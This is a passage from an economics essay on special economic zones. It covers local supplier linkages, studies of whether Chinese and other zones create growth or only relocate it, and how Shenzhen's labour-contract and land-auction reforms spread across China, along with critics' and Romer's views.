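These explanations fit together fairly well. Rodrik explains why nobody blocked the zone, while Subramanian and Roy explain why it had customers and why the government did not spoil it. Sugar money also helped to pay for the zone. Local investors, many of them from sugar families, held about half of its capital, which is unusual, so much of the profit belonged to people who lived there. The case is also a problem for Schrank's argument, since the home market was far smaller than the Dominican one, yet local manufacturers learned to sell abroad.

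The wage linkage weakened when the international system of clothing quotas ended in 2005. Some of the investors who had come for the quotas left, and employment in the sector fell below 70,000. From 2006 the government abolished the separate legal status and moved companies towards a common 15 per cent tax on profits, although exporters kept some tax relief until 2018.

### A gold mine with few workers

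Wages were a large part of what the host gained from each of these zones. The Yanacocha gold mine in the Peruvian Andes is a useful comparison for an AI-run enclave because it employs few people relative to the value of what it produces, though an AI-run enclave might employ even fewer. The mine is not in a special economic zone, but it is close to a textbook enclave because it uses foreign capital and imported machinery to produce gold that goes straight abroad.

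Around 2000 the mine began to buy more from local firms. In *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (2013), Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud used household surveys from 1997 to 2006 to compare incomes in and around Cajamarca, the city where the mine bought its local supplies, with incomes further away. A 10 per cent increase in local purchases was associated with a rise of about 1.7 per cent in the real income of nearby households, and the effect faded with distance.

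A mine also pays taxes, and part of that money returns to the local government, so public spending might have raised incomes instead. Aragón and Rud tested this and found that it did not explain the result. The benefit also reached people who had no direct dealings with the mine, such as farmers near the city, who could sell more food at better prices.

So an enclave with few workers can still raise incomes around it if it buys things that local people can supply. Yanacocha bought more locally partly because its owners chose to, under pressure to show that the region was gaining from the mine. They also could not threaten to move the gold to another country. A host has much less bargaining power over a garment factory, because the factory can leave.

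### Why some local firms get the orders

The main requirement seems to be a good enough supplier. UNIDO's researchers interviewed managers in Masan and in Korea's smaller zone at Iri, and all of them said they chose materials on commercial grounds and would buy a Korean product if it was as good as the imported one and cost no more. A few accepted slightly worse parts while they helped the supplier improve. The firms were not a random sample, and managers may exaggerate their open-mindedness, but their account fits the timing, since purchases rose as Korean industry became more competitive. The USAID programme also shows that goodwill achieves little when there are no suppliers to buy from.

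How much a zone buys from its host also depends on what it makes. In 1985 Masan's shoe factories bought 77 per cent of their materials in Korea, while makers of precision machinery bought 16 per cent. A host should expect few orders at first if its own industry is far from able to make what the zone's factories need.

Duty rules can keep a capable local supplier from selling to a zone. A local mill that pays duty on imported yarn can't match the price of a foreign mill whose cloth enters the zone duty-free, even if it weaves just as well. Governments can fix this by exempting or refunding the duty on imported materials used in goods sold to the zone, which the World Bank calls equal footing. The Dominican Republic had such a law, but according to Schrank, an overzealous and sometimes corrupt customs service often prevented firms from using it.

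Korea went beyond equal footing and favoured Korean materials over imports. In 1985 and early 1986, an exporter with a confirmed foreign order could borrow 92 per cent of the order's value to buy Korean materials, but only 64 per cent to import materials. These terms applied to exporters both inside and outside the zones.

O'Flaherty and UNIDO disagree about how much such measures mattered in Masan. O'Flaherty holds that policy produced most of the zone's linkages. UNIDO found that the government had encouraged local buying without ordering it or subsidising zone firms in particular, and gave most of the credit to the growing competitiveness of Korean industry. These views are closer than they look, because the Korean government had spent two decades building up that industry. Policy probably mattered a great deal, but most of it applied to the whole country.

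Scarce labour helps in a different way. Masan's firms turned to outside workshops when they had more orders than their own staff could handle. Once a zone's firms have hired most of the people who want to work there, they have to raise wages or send work out, and either strengthens a linkage with the host economy. They have less reason to do either where many people are still waiting for jobs, as was the case in most poor countries with zones.

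The case for domestic ownership is the weakest. It is plausible, because a foreign subsidiary tends to buy from its parent's usual suppliers, while a local owner knows local firms and is more likely to reinvest at home. The evidence from Mauritius supports it. But in Masan, wholly Korean firms held only 10.5 per cent of the capital in 1986, long after local purchases had levelled off, so domestic ownership cannot explain the earlier rise in those purchases.

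Linkages can also take longer to appear than most studies last. In the early 1980s, Malaysia's zones bought 2.9 per cent of their materials from local firms outside them. The country's electronics industry grew up in Penang around a zone that opened in 1972. Penang now has more than 3,000 small and medium-sized local firms supplying some 350 multinational subsidiaries, according to Yusuf (2023), in *It Is Time to Do Away with Special Economic Zones*. These figures do not show how much the local firms sell, but someone who had measured Penang's linkages after ten years would hardly have predicted so many suppliers. Yusuf regards Penang as an exception and thinks that most zones remain enclaves.

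## Whether zones create growth or move it

Penang's electronics suppliers developed around a zone, but they might have developed without it. A thriving zone is weak evidence that the policy works. The government may have chosen a place that was about to grow anyway (selection), or firms may have moved in from elsewhere in the country (displacement), in which case the host economy has gained little.

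### Good sites and short moves

Governments rarely choose zone sites at random. Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, report that China's central government approved early zones where the location, local industry and workforce were already favourable. The 663 zones that Chinese provinces created in 2006 were spread over much of the country, but the typical county that got one had started with 2.3 times the output and nearly four times as many manufacturing firms as the typical county that did not. Selection also happens within cities. Zheng, Sun and colleagues, in *The Birth of Edge Cities in China*, point out that a mayor has career reasons to want growth and, when he picks the site for a new industrial park, can foresee where shops and housing will follow.

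The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. Suppose output rises by 60 per cent in a city that gets a zone and by 45 per cent in a similar city that does not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, attributes the 15-point difference to the zone. A lasting advantage such as a port does not distort the comparison if it makes the city richer but not faster-growing. The method assumes that the two cities would have grown at the same pace without the zone. Researchers can check whether they did before the zone opened, but not whether they would have continued to.

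Displacement is harder to remove. Suppose two neighbouring districts have 100 firms each, and one becomes a zone. Ten firms move there from the other district, and nobody starts a new one. The zone now has 110 firms and its neighbour 90, so the comparison shows a gain of 20 although the total is still 200. Each move counts twice because it adds a firm to the zone and removes one from the district it is compared with.

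If a zone has *n* new firms and *m* that moved from the neighboring district, the two areas together have gained *n* firms. Comparing them shows a difference of *n* + 2*m*, because each move adds a firm to the zone and removes one from its neighbor. Comparing the zone with a district too far away to have lost firms to it removes one *m*, but the other remains because firms that moved in still count as gains. A distant district is also less likely to resemble the zone, so choosing one to reduce the error from displacement often increases the error from selection.

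Spillovers cause the opposite error. If the zone helps its neighbour grow, the gap between them narrows and the comparison understates the zone's effect.

### Early and late zones in China

China opened its zones in waves: 4 in 1979–83, 66 in 1984–91, 559 in 1992–99 and 943 in 2000–08. This let Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compare municipalities that gained a zone in the earlier rounds with those that gained one later. Zones brought in foreign direct investment without crowding out domestic investment, and wages rose more than the local cost of living.

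Wang tried to separate new investment from diverted investment. *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang 2019), a summary of this research for policymakers, reports that a municipality's own zones raised its foreign investment per head by 112 per cent, while zones in adjacent municipalities drew away 33 per cent. If every municipality had zones, each would gain the first amount and lose the second, so on these figures most of the investment was new. But the 33 per cent covers only adjacent municipalities, so investment diverted from elsewhere in China still counts as new. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth of surrounding areas?* (Frick and Rodríguez-Pose 2019) attributes a figure of 58 per cent to Wang's 2013 paper.

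The later zones brought smaller benefits and smaller wage increases than the early ones, and they distorted firms' choice of location more. Wang's explanation is that they were close substitutes for existing zones. When Shenzhen was one of four zones, a foreign firm that wanted its terms had few other places to go. By 2008 China had created more than 1,500 zones, so a new one mostly gave investors another location to choose from.

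The early municipalities also had better roads, ports, telephone networks and banks, so their zones might have done better even if they had opened later. The two explanations are hard to tell apart. If later zones did worse because of their sites, a government should choose better sites, but if they did worse because zones compete with one another, it should stop adding them. Wang also found larger effects in municipalities with several zones than in those with one. This is slightly at odds with the idea that extra zones add little, unless the most promising places got several.

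Wang expects more displacement in rich countries, where workers and capital move easily. In China both were less mobile, and the zones offered better property protection and infrastructure than firms could find outside. In a country where firms already have these advantages, a tax break is more likely to change only where they put their factories.

### A richer city, but not a faster one

Foreign investment is only a means to growth, so Alder, Shao and Zilibotti looked at the GDP of 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 in *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (2013, final version 2016). In their main estimate, a zone approved by the central government raised a city's GDP by about 12 per cent. When they let the effect build up over time, it reached about 20 per cent after ten years and then levelled off.

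A gain of 20 per cent over a decade is about 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. After that the city is richer than it would have been but grows no faster than other cities. Shenzhen's share of Guangdong's output followed the same pattern on a much larger scale.

To test for selection, Alder and his co-authors repeated the analysis for inland provinces only, where the government had mostly given zones to provincial capitals under a fixed rule, and the effect remained. They also found no sign that cities had begun to pull ahead just before their zones opened. Local officials might have inflated their statistics to make a zone look successful, so the economists checked the results against electricity use and satellite measurements of light at night, and both confirmed them.

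Displacement was harder to rule out. A Chinese prefecture contains a city and a large area around it. The areas outside the city also gained, which is evidence against displacement over short distances, but Alder and colleagues say they cannot exclude losses in other prefectures. Most of the extra GDP came from additional buildings and machinery. The evidence for higher productivity was weaker, and it disappeared in the inland sample. Long-distance displacement is therefore more plausible, since much of the investment in buildings and machinery could have gone to another city.

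The panel also begins eight years after Shenzhen became a zone, so it has no data on Shenzhen from before the change. The 20 per cent figure measures the effect of later zones on fairly ordinary cities.

### Firm by firm

Lu and colleagues, who include Wang, worked at a much finer scale. They used China's 2004 and 2008 economic censuses, which cover all manufacturing firms, and determined whether each of 3.1 million firms was in a provincial zone created in 2006. The table gives the extra growth they found after about two years in three of their comparisons.

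| Comparison | Capital | Employment | Output | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone villages with other villages in the same county | 58% | 35% | 49% | 29% |
| Land just inside a zone boundary with land just outside | 63% | 50% | 60% | 27% |
| Counties that gained a zone with counties that did not | 13% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

The paper treats these logarithmic estimates as percentages, which is a good approximation for small changes but too low for large ones. Converted exactly, the first row would show 78 per cent more capital, 41 per cent more employment and 64 per cent more output.

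The boundary comparison uses land within a kilometre of the zone boundary, where conditions on both sides should be similar. It therefore protects best against selection, but it is also the most exposed to firms moving across the boundary. Such moves may explain why its estimates for capital, employment and output are the highest of the three, but other differences between the samples could also explain this.

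The county comparison is the most useful on displacement, because counties as a whole would have gained nothing if the zones had only drawn firms from neighbouring villages. Output in counties with zones rose by 17 per cent. Lu and colleagues also estimated that in villages outside a zone but in the same county as one, output rose by about 12 per cent and employment by 7 per cent, so these villages seem to have gained from the zone too. Selection is a bigger worry at the county level, because the counties with zones were richer to begin with. The researchers allowed for those differences, and counties with and without zones had been growing at similar rates before 2006.

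Firms opening and closing accounted for between 80 and 90 per cent of the effect on capital, employment and output, while existing firms changed little. An earlier draft of the study, *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2015), reported that these openings and closures mattered more than relocations. But an investor who had planned a factory in another county might build it in the zone instead. The census would count it as a new firm, although the country had gained nothing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and better data on firms' addresses would not solve it.

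They also estimated whether the zones were worth their cost. They used the county comparison to calculate what profits and wage bills would have been without the zones from 2006 to 2008, and counted the difference, 22.60 billion US dollars, as the benefit. Governments gave up 6.98 billion in tax, which leaves a net benefit of 15.62 billion.

This is probably too high. Lu and colleagues, unlike Warr, count the whole extra wage bill as a gain, without subtracting what the workers would have earned elsewhere. Judging by their other estimates, about three quarters of that increase came from hiring more people and the rest from higher pay. If the additional workers would have earned 70 per cent as much without the zone, the net benefit falls to about 9 billion dollars. The calculation also leaves out the cost of roads and utilities, and the losses of villagers, whose land city governments often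 took at less than its market price. Any profits that moved from other counties would reduce the total further.

It is also unclear who received the gains. *Winners and losers of multinational firm entry into developing countries* (2012) covers Chinese cities that became zones in the 1980s and 1990s. Output per worker rose there, but median wages rose only modestly while local prices and inequality increased. Most of the gain from higher productivity went to profits. Wang found that wages outpaced the cost of living, which is a more favorable result, but the two findings could both be true because average wages can rise a good deal when the median does not.

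The results also become weaker at larger scales. Alder and his co-authors found that zones approved only by a province, the kind Lu and colleagues studied, had no significant effect on a city's GDP. Wu and Burge (2017) used province-level data from 1999 to 2012 and found some evidence that trade zones increased employment linked to foreign investment, but no evidence that industrial development zones did. This would fit with industrial zones moving jobs around within a province, or with their creating too few jobs to show up in provincial totals.

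### Outside China

Few countries publish reliable figures for individual zones, so Frick and Rodríguez-Pose used night-time light as a stand-in for economic activity in and around 346 zones in 22 emerging countries from 2007 to 2012. Where a zone's light grew ten percentage points faster, light within 10 kilometres grew 3.8 points faster and light within 50 kilometres grew 2.2 points faster. Once they allowed for differences between regions, these figures fell to 2.7 and 0.2 points, and the 50-kilometre figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

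All the places in this study are near a zone, so it shows only that fast-growing zones tend to have fast-growing surroundings. A new motorway, for example, could speed up growth in both. The regional adjustment suggests that such shared causes were important. It raised the share of variation the model explained at 50 kilometres from 20 to 94 per cent, so most of the changes at that distance were region-wide.

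Areas around zones grew faster when a city of at least 300,000 people was close by, while the zone's age and any focus on high technology made no detectable difference. Huang, Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Is the special economic zone an effective policy tool for promoting polycentricity?*, likewise found that Chinese zones did most to create new urban centres when they were 5 to 15 kilometres from an existing one.

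Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries*, found that the zones themselves also did better near large cities and existing industry. Like Farole, they found no consistent relationship between incentives and performance. Selection may partly explain this, since governments with poor sites have more need to offer generous terms. Many of these zones grew no faster than the rest of their country.

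The evidence from India is mixed. Chaurey (2017), cited by Lu and colleagues, found that an Indian tax scheme for firms in particular locations was followed by large increases in jobs, capital and output, with no sign that firms had relocated. India's zones have a weaker record. Leong (2013) found that zones in India and China did little for the export growth of local industries. Alkon (2018), in *Do Special Economic Zones Induce Developmental Spillovers?*, found that Indian zones had largely failed to bring social and economic development to the areas around them.

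Görg and Mulyukova's *Place-Based Policies and Firm Performance* studies India and allows for another kind of selection, that better firms may be the ones that enter zones. It found that zones did not make the firms inside more productive on average, and that nearby firms did worse. This is consistent with displacement, although the nearby firms could also have lost skilled staff to the zone.

There is less evidence from Africa. *Place-Based Policies and Household Wealth in Africa*, by Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova, used household surveys from several countries and found that people who lived close to a new zone became wealthier relative to those further away. This comparison can't show how much of the gain came at the expense of the people further away.

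Recent work examines how zones affect innovation. Hussinger and Palladini (2025) study China in *Do China's special economic zones increase incentives to invest in R&D?*, and *Special economic zones and innovation in developing and emerging economies* (2026) looks across countries. Selection is at least as serious a problem here, because a firm that already does a lot of research is more likely to qualify for a high-technology zone. Research spending would therefore be high inside the zone even if the zone had no effect on it.

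### What a comparison of places leaves out

These studies compare places with one another, so they cannot detect a change that reaches every place at once. Suppose a zone tries out a new law and its output rises by 20 per cent. The government then adopts the law everywhere, and output in the rest of the country rises by 15 per cent. The zone's measured effect is now only 5 percentage points, but it would have been 20 if the law had stayed inside the zone. A zone that changed its whole country could therefore look less effective than one that changed nothing outside its borders.

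The usual statistical controls make this blind spot larger. Alder and his co-authors remove anything that affected all the cities in a province equally in a given year, so that they don't mistake a provincial boom for the effect of a zone. This is sensible, but it also removes any effect Shenzhen had on Guangdong as a whole. Harm to the whole country is missed in the same way. If a successful zone let a government put off reforming the rest of the economy, every other place would be poorer and the zone would look better by comparison.

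Frick and Rodríguez-Pose conclude that zones can help particular localities but are unlikely to transform a country. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. It suggests that growth does not spread far from a zone through local contact, but a national government can apply a zone's rules a thousand kilometres away.

Comparing whole countries would not help much, because there are few of them and those that create zones usually change many other policies at the same time. The better evidence on legal change is the historical record of who proposed a rule, where officials first tried it and why the rest of the country adopted it.

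## How a zone's rules spread to the rest of the country

Fixed-term labour contracts and the sale of land-use rights are now ordinary parts of Chinese law. Shenzhen tried both before national rules allowed them. Officials there usually acted first and found a legal basis later.

### Contract labour

In the late 1970s the Chinese authorities assigned workers to state enterprises, often for political reasons, and the jobs were for life, an arrangement known as the iron rice bowl. Yuan Geng ran Shekou, an industrial zone at the western end of Shenzhen that belonged to China Merchants, a state company in Hong Kong. According to *Learning from Shenzhen* (O'Donnell, Wong and Bach, 2017), he petitioned Vice-Premier Gu Mu in 1980 to let him recruit directly instead of taking whoever the Ministry of Transportation sent. Gu agreed, and by 1982 Shekou was hiring through fairly open applications and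 interviews, and Yuan's managers were visiting universities to find recruits.

Firms in the zones could also hire people on fixed-term contracts, dismiss poor performers and adjust pay to the market. Zeng (2012), in *China's Special Economic Zones and Industrial Clusters*, credits the zones with creating the first labour market of China's reform period.

Foreign investors liked the change, but workers in state factories had reason to fear it. In Beijing, Chen Yun and Bo Yibo, two of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, worried that Shenzhen's methods as a whole would turn China from a socialist country into a capitalist one.

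Contract hiring spread anyway, and by 1985 it had reached many parts of the country, according to an article that year in the CUHK Bulletin, a magazine of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In 1986 the State Council, China's cabinet, required state enterprises to put new recruits on contracts but let existing workers keep their permanent jobs, so the change did not at first hurt the people with the most to lose. The Labour Law of 1994 extended contracts to employees generally, fourteen years after Gu had approved Yuan's petition.

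### Selling the use of land

Shenzhen began to trade in land because it was short of money. The central government had budgeted 30 million yuan for infrastructure, but Luo Jinxing, a housing official, estimated that four square kilometres of Luohu district alone would need a billion yuan. On 1 January 1980, before the city had a full government, he signed an agreement with Liu Tianjiu, an investor from Hong Kong, to build a commercial housing estate. Shenzhen was to receive 85 per cent of the profit, and the first two phases earned it 5 million yuan. O'Donnell and colleagues point out that only five or six years earlier, crowds had beaten people as "capitalists" for raising ducks and geese.

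The law came after development had begun. In November 1981, Guangdong Province let investors apply to use land in Shenzhen for 20 to 50 years at standard yearly fees. A year later, the zone government under Mayor Liang Xiang issued a development plan that retroactively protected at least three years of earlier projects.

Zeng reports that the fees came to only 1.5 per cent of government revenue in 1986. Officials also negotiated every transfer case by case, which was slow and invited corruption. Shenzhen looked to Hong Kong for a better system and chose open competition. On 1 December 1987 it auctioned the right to build housing on 8,588 square metres in Luohu. The winner paid 5.25 million yuan, 2.6 times the starting price.

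China's 1982 Constitution forbade anyone to sell or lease land. Cheng's *China's evolving economic zones* quotes Guo Wanda of the China Development Institute, a Shenzhen think tank, acknowledging that such auctions were unconstitutional at the time. In April 1988, just over four months after the sale, the National People's Congress amended the Constitution to allow transfers of the right to use land. The state still owned the land itself, which made the change easier to reconcile with socialism.

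The amendment allowed other cities to hold auctions but did not require them to, and many kept negotiating sales. Shenzhen itself did not abolish negotiated transfers of commercial land until 2001. The rest of the country followed in 2002, and the rule was extended to industrial land in 2007. The practice therefore took well over a decade to spread, even though the legal permission had spread within months. Officials had a reason to delay, since negotiated sales let them offer cheap sites to factories they wanted to attract.

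Other Shenzhen trials spread across the country. The city invited building firms from all over China to bid for construction work, which had previously gone to local teams whatever they charged. It also sold homes to workers instead of subsidising their rent, and the State Council made selling urban housing part of national policy in 1994.

### From four zones to the coast and the interior

The central government also extended the zones' whole package of tax breaks, easier trade and local discretion. The dates below come mainly from Zeng.

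| Year | Places that gained zone policies |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen |
| 1984 | 14 more coastal cities |
| 1985 | Parts of the Pearl River, Yangtze and Min deltas |
| 1988 | Hainan, an island province |
| 1990 | Pudong, in Shanghai |
| 1992 | Inland provincial capitals, and 35 more development zones |

The 1984 decision followed a visit to Shenzhen by Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, who publicly approved of the zone. The evidence for extending the policy was thin. Between 1980 and 1984 output grew by 58 per cent a year in Shenzhen and 32 per cent in Zhuhai, but by only 13 per cent in Xiamen and 9 per cent in Shantou, which was slightly below the national rate. Deng was generalising from Shenzhen, the fastest-growing zone, which is next to Hong Kong.

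Critics soon found weaknesses in that case too. In 1985 Chen Wenhong, a scholar in Hong Kong, argued that Shenzhen was living off the rest of China, because much of its income came from reselling imported goods to the interior. In the same period officials on Hainan, which had trading privileges but was not yet a special economic zone, caused a scandal by importing some 89,000 cars, many for resale on the mainland. Deng now described Shenzhen as an experiment that might fail.

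The zones survived, but after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, conservatives in Beijing again asked whether the reforms were socialist or capitalist. In January 1992 Deng, by then 87 and without formal office, went back to Shenzhen and urged officials to be bolder. He insisted that the zones were socialist, since foreign firms accounted for only about a quarter of Shenzhen's investment. That October a Party congress adopted a "socialist market economy" as the national aim.

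Deng's tour was one of several reasons for the change. Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, points to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which pushed China's leaders to act decisively in 1992 and 1993, and to the years of local trials that had given them some idea of what might work. Zone policies had also reached the whole coast by then. The tour mattered mainly because it settled whether China would keep those policies.

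### Why other places copied Shenzhen

**Demonstration** shows officials elsewhere that a rule works and that the people who tried it have not been punished. The second mattered at least as much just after the Cultural Revolution, because Deng himself had fallen from power for his views on the economy. Liang Xiang spoke of an "ant theory", in which one scout ant finds something sweet and the others follow. He meant investors, but the theory also fits cautious officials. Heilmann (2008) similarly argues in *Experimentation under Hierarchy* that a series of trials helped China's leaders change state enterprises despite vested interests and ideological opposition.

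**Competition between localities** can spread a rule even if nobody learns anything from it. Foreign firms in the zones paid 15 per cent tax on profits while domestic firms paid 30 per cent, so a city that wanted foreign factories had reason to seek similar terms. Zeng thinks this rivalry made the zones more efficient. But the historian Philip Huang writes that since the mid-1990s local governments have typically offered investors land and infrastructure below cost, added subsidies and tax privileges, and got round the formal rules on labour and the environment. By 2004 China had nearly 7,000 industrial parks. The central government then cut the number to 1,568 by the end of 2006 and reduced their planned area by about three quarters.

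The prospect of **promotion** gives local leaders a personal reason to take part in policy trials. Officials in China depend on their superiors for promotion, and a successful trial gets their superiors' attention. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, compiled 19,812 government documents on 633 policy trials that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. They found that leaders with better prospects of promotion were more likely to take part. During a trial, local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, and those with ambitious leaders increased spending most. Ambitious officials also carried out the policy differently from their peers, which may have helped them stand out.

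Under **central selection**, local officials improvise, but senior leaders decide which of these trials to protect, stop or spread. Heilmann calls this tinkering "under the shadow of hierarchy". In Wang and Yang's data, 53.9 per cent of the trials became national policy. Not all the trials were real tests, since the government had published a timetable for national adoption before 30.7 per cent of them began.

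Yuan Geng also tried political reforms in Shekou, and what happened to them shows how much selection mattered. In 1983 he set up an elected management committee. He hoped to extend elections to political posts throughout Shenzhen, but Beijing refused. As a compromise, Shekou's employees could elect seven of a company's eleven directors. In October 1986 the *Shenzhen Youth Herald*, a newspaper read nationwide, published an article supporting Deng's retirement. The authorities closed the paper in 1987 and banned the editor responsible from journalism for life.

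Labour contracts and elections started in the same small district under the same manager, but only the contracts became national law. This was probably because contracts helped the central leadership get the growth it wanted, while elections threatened its control over appointments. How well each reform worked locally cannot explain the difference.

Heilmann finds that the system has a strong capacity to learn in foreign trade but very little in the fight against corruption. The central government has taken tighter control under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012. Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, add "nationwide coordinated work" to Heilmann's sequence of local trial and wider diffusion. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which examines two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, concludes that experimenting,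 once optional for local governments, is now obligatory.

### Attracting investment when promises are weak

A zone can also change its host without anyone copying its rules. Litwack and Qian (1996) modelled a government that must maintain social spending and cannot make a binding promise to investors. Together, these two problems can trap an economy.

Suppose the government must raise 100 a year for pensions and food subsidies. If firms invest, the economy produces 500 and a tax of 20 per cent is enough. If they do not, it produces 200 and the tax has to be 50 per cent. The government may promise 20 per cent, but firms know it will charge 50 if it runs short. They therefore don't invest, which causes the shortfall.

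Building a little infrastructure in every province may not attract any investors. Spending the same money in one zone might, because good roads and power there could make a factory profitable even if taxes go up. The new factories then enlarge the tax base, so the government can afford lower taxes and its promise of them is easier to believe. In this way a zone can act as a catalyst for the rest of the economy. Litwack and Qian accept that concentrating the spending diverts resources inefficiently and widens the gap between regions.

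*Balanced or Unbalanced Development*, a later version of the paper, uses the model to interpret China's zones and coastal open areas. The model fits the early behaviour of foreign investors quite well. In 1981 the four zones received 59.8 per cent of all foreign direct investment in China, most of it in Shenzhen. By 1984 their share had fallen to 26 per cent.

The model fits the government's behaviour less well, because at first Beijing concentrated permission in Shenzhen more than money. Its initial budget for Shenzhen was tiny compared with what Luo thought the city needed. Between 1980 and 1985 Shenzhen pieced together almost 6 billion yuan for basic infrastructure, with or without official approval.

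### What a favoured site can teach

A trial is a poor guide to a national policy if the place that runs it is unusual. Suppose a policy raises output by 2 per cent in an average county and by 5 per cent in a rich one. If the government tries it in a rich county, and local leaders spend enough extra money to add another percentage point, the trial will show a gain of 6 per cent, three times what the policy alone would achieve in an average county.

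Wang and Yang found both problems in China. In 80.7 per cent of the trials, the sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part, and in about half of all trials they differed from a representative sample by a statistically significant amount. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' incentives. Ambitious local leaders were keener to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political connections. The extra spending during trials did not continue when a policy went national.

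The central government did not fully allow for any of this. Wang and Yang show it using trial sites that received unexpected income from land sales during a trial. The money had nothing to do with the merits of the policy, but policies tried in those places were more likely to become national. Once a policy became national, places that resembled its trial sites benefited most. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025), still reports that site selection was biased, that some effort could not be repeated, and that the central government learned imperfectly from the trials.

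There is a case for choosing unusually capable trial sites. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026), a paper on statistical methods that uses one of the Chinese trials as an example, points out that the central government usually sets a policy's aim and leaves the details to the trial sites. A capable local government may work out details that others can use. This is a good reason to choose such sites if the government wants to learn how to run a land auction, but a weaker one if it wants to know how much an auction will raise. Luohu had a railway station on the line to Hong Kong and a great deal of new building, so the price there was little guide to what land would fetch in a poor inland county.

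The findings apply only loosely to Shenzhen's early years because most of the data come from later. Ministries started fewer than ten new trials a year on average in the 1980s and 1990s, compared with 76 in 2013. The documents also leave out local trials that the central government never endorsed.

The government chose the first zones to test different models, not simply for their promise. It picked two weakly developed border areas and two established ports, although Wu Nansheng, a Guangdong leader who later ran the province's zones, had at first preferred Shantou because it had a port, industry and plenty of workers. *What Kind of Model?* (2019) adds that the government put the zones away from centres such as Shanghai, where failure would have been harder to contain. This design was more informative than those of most later trials, but in 1984 the leadership drew its lesson mainly from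 Shenzhen.

### The case for the villages

Some economists think Shenzhen gets too much credit for China's take-off. Yasheng Huang argues in *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008) that it began with private business in the countryside. In November 1978 farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui Province, divided their collective's land among households. Each household owed a quota and kept what it grew beyond that. When the first outside officials arrived in Shenzhen in 1979, they found that this system had already spread to the 21 communes of the surrounding county.

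The scale of the rural changes supports Huang. By the official measure, the number of poor people in rural China fell from 250 million in 1978 to 125 million in 1985. By the end of 1985, the four zones had received only $1.17 billion of foreign direct investment, little more than a dollar per person in China. That seems too little to have caused much of the fall in poverty.

Rural industry also grew without zone privileges. Township and village enterprises, as rural firms were officially called, employed 28 million people in 1978 and 135 million in 1996. Huang calculates that more than 10 million of the 12 million such enterprises in 1985 were private, although the name suggests that local governments owned them. Zeng, who admires the zones, says that most of China's industrial clusters also emerged spontaneously and received government help later. One such cluster is Datang, a town in Zhejiang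 Province where nearly 5,000 firms make socks.

In its strongest form, this account also holds that zone policies did harm by giving foreign firms tax terms and legal protection that domestic private firms lacked. In Huang's view, the government then made matters worse in the 1990s by shifting its attention and credit from rural entrepreneurs to the big cities.

Ronald Coase and Ning Wang view the zones more favourably. In *How China Became Capitalist* (2012), they describe the special economic zones as one of four "marginal revolutions", alongside household farming, rural industry and self-employment in the cities. All four began at the edges of the planned economy, where the state had less to lose. The large state enterprises at its centre changed much later.

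Timing and scale suggest that the villages were the main source of growth in the early 1980s, but legal changes came more evenly from the villages and the zones. The constitutional amendment of April 1988 allowed the transfer of land-use rights, which Shenzhen had just tried, and gave legal standing to private firms, which had been growing in villages and small towns for years.

Even the part of the change that came from the zones might have happened without Shenzhen. Shanghai was preparing its own land sales, and in the summer of 1988 it leased a plot to a foreign investor by tender. Shenzhen may have brought the change forward by only a year or two.

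The case for the zones' influence is stronger for later decades. Philip Huang argues that neither private firms nor township enterprises can explain what happened after the mid-1990s, when local governments drove development by competing for outside investment. They offered cheap land, ready infrastructure and flexible rules, much as Shenzhen had in the 1980s.

The rural reform also shows that a new rule can spread without starting in a special zone. *Laboratories of Authoritarianism*, a law article, treats the break-up of collective farming and the zones as the same kind of experimentation, and lists illegality among the distinguishing features of such experiments. Xiaogang had no fence and no special legal status, yet by the end of 1983 nearly all of China's farming households were working under some version of its system. Shenzhen's labour contracts spread much more slowly. In both cases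 local people broke a rule and senior politicians protected them. The zones added a legal setting in which foreigners felt safe enough to invest.

### Whether zones weaken public authority

Critics of zones accept that zone rules spread, but they think this often harms the public. The anthropologist Aihwa Ong, in *Neoliberalism as Exception* (2006), describes governments in Asia that give different groups different rights. A foreign investor may get strong legal protection while a migrant worker in the same zone gets very little. Keller Easterling, who writes about architecture and politics, argues in *Extrastatecraft* (2014) that consultants and developers copy zones from country to country as a ready-made formula, and that decisions a legislature might have debated are instead made out of public view, in contracts and technical standards. In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), the historian Quinn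 Slobodian focuses on libertarians who value zones because zones put capital beyond voters' control.

On this view, a country that copies its zones often copies their exemptions. The Chinese record partly supports the critics. Labour contracts took away workers' security, and competition for investment led many local governments to ignore labour and environmental rules. But the central state did not weaken. It closed thousands of industrial parks, silenced a newspaper and decided which of Shenzhen's reforms could spread beyond the city. Land sales also gave local governments a new source of income. The public lacked a say in how officials used their power, both in Shenzhen and in the rest of China.

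The economist Paul Romer, who gave a well-known talk on charter cities in 2009, thinks zones can strengthen public authority. In his proposal, a poor country would set aside empty land for a new city with better rules, and a richer country could guarantee those rules. Nobody would have to live there, so the rules would apply only to people who had chosen them. If the city succeeded, its example would encourage the host to reform, as Hong Kong's had encouraged China. Romer also wants "electoral accountability for the people who run the zone", which would answer part of Slobodian's objection.

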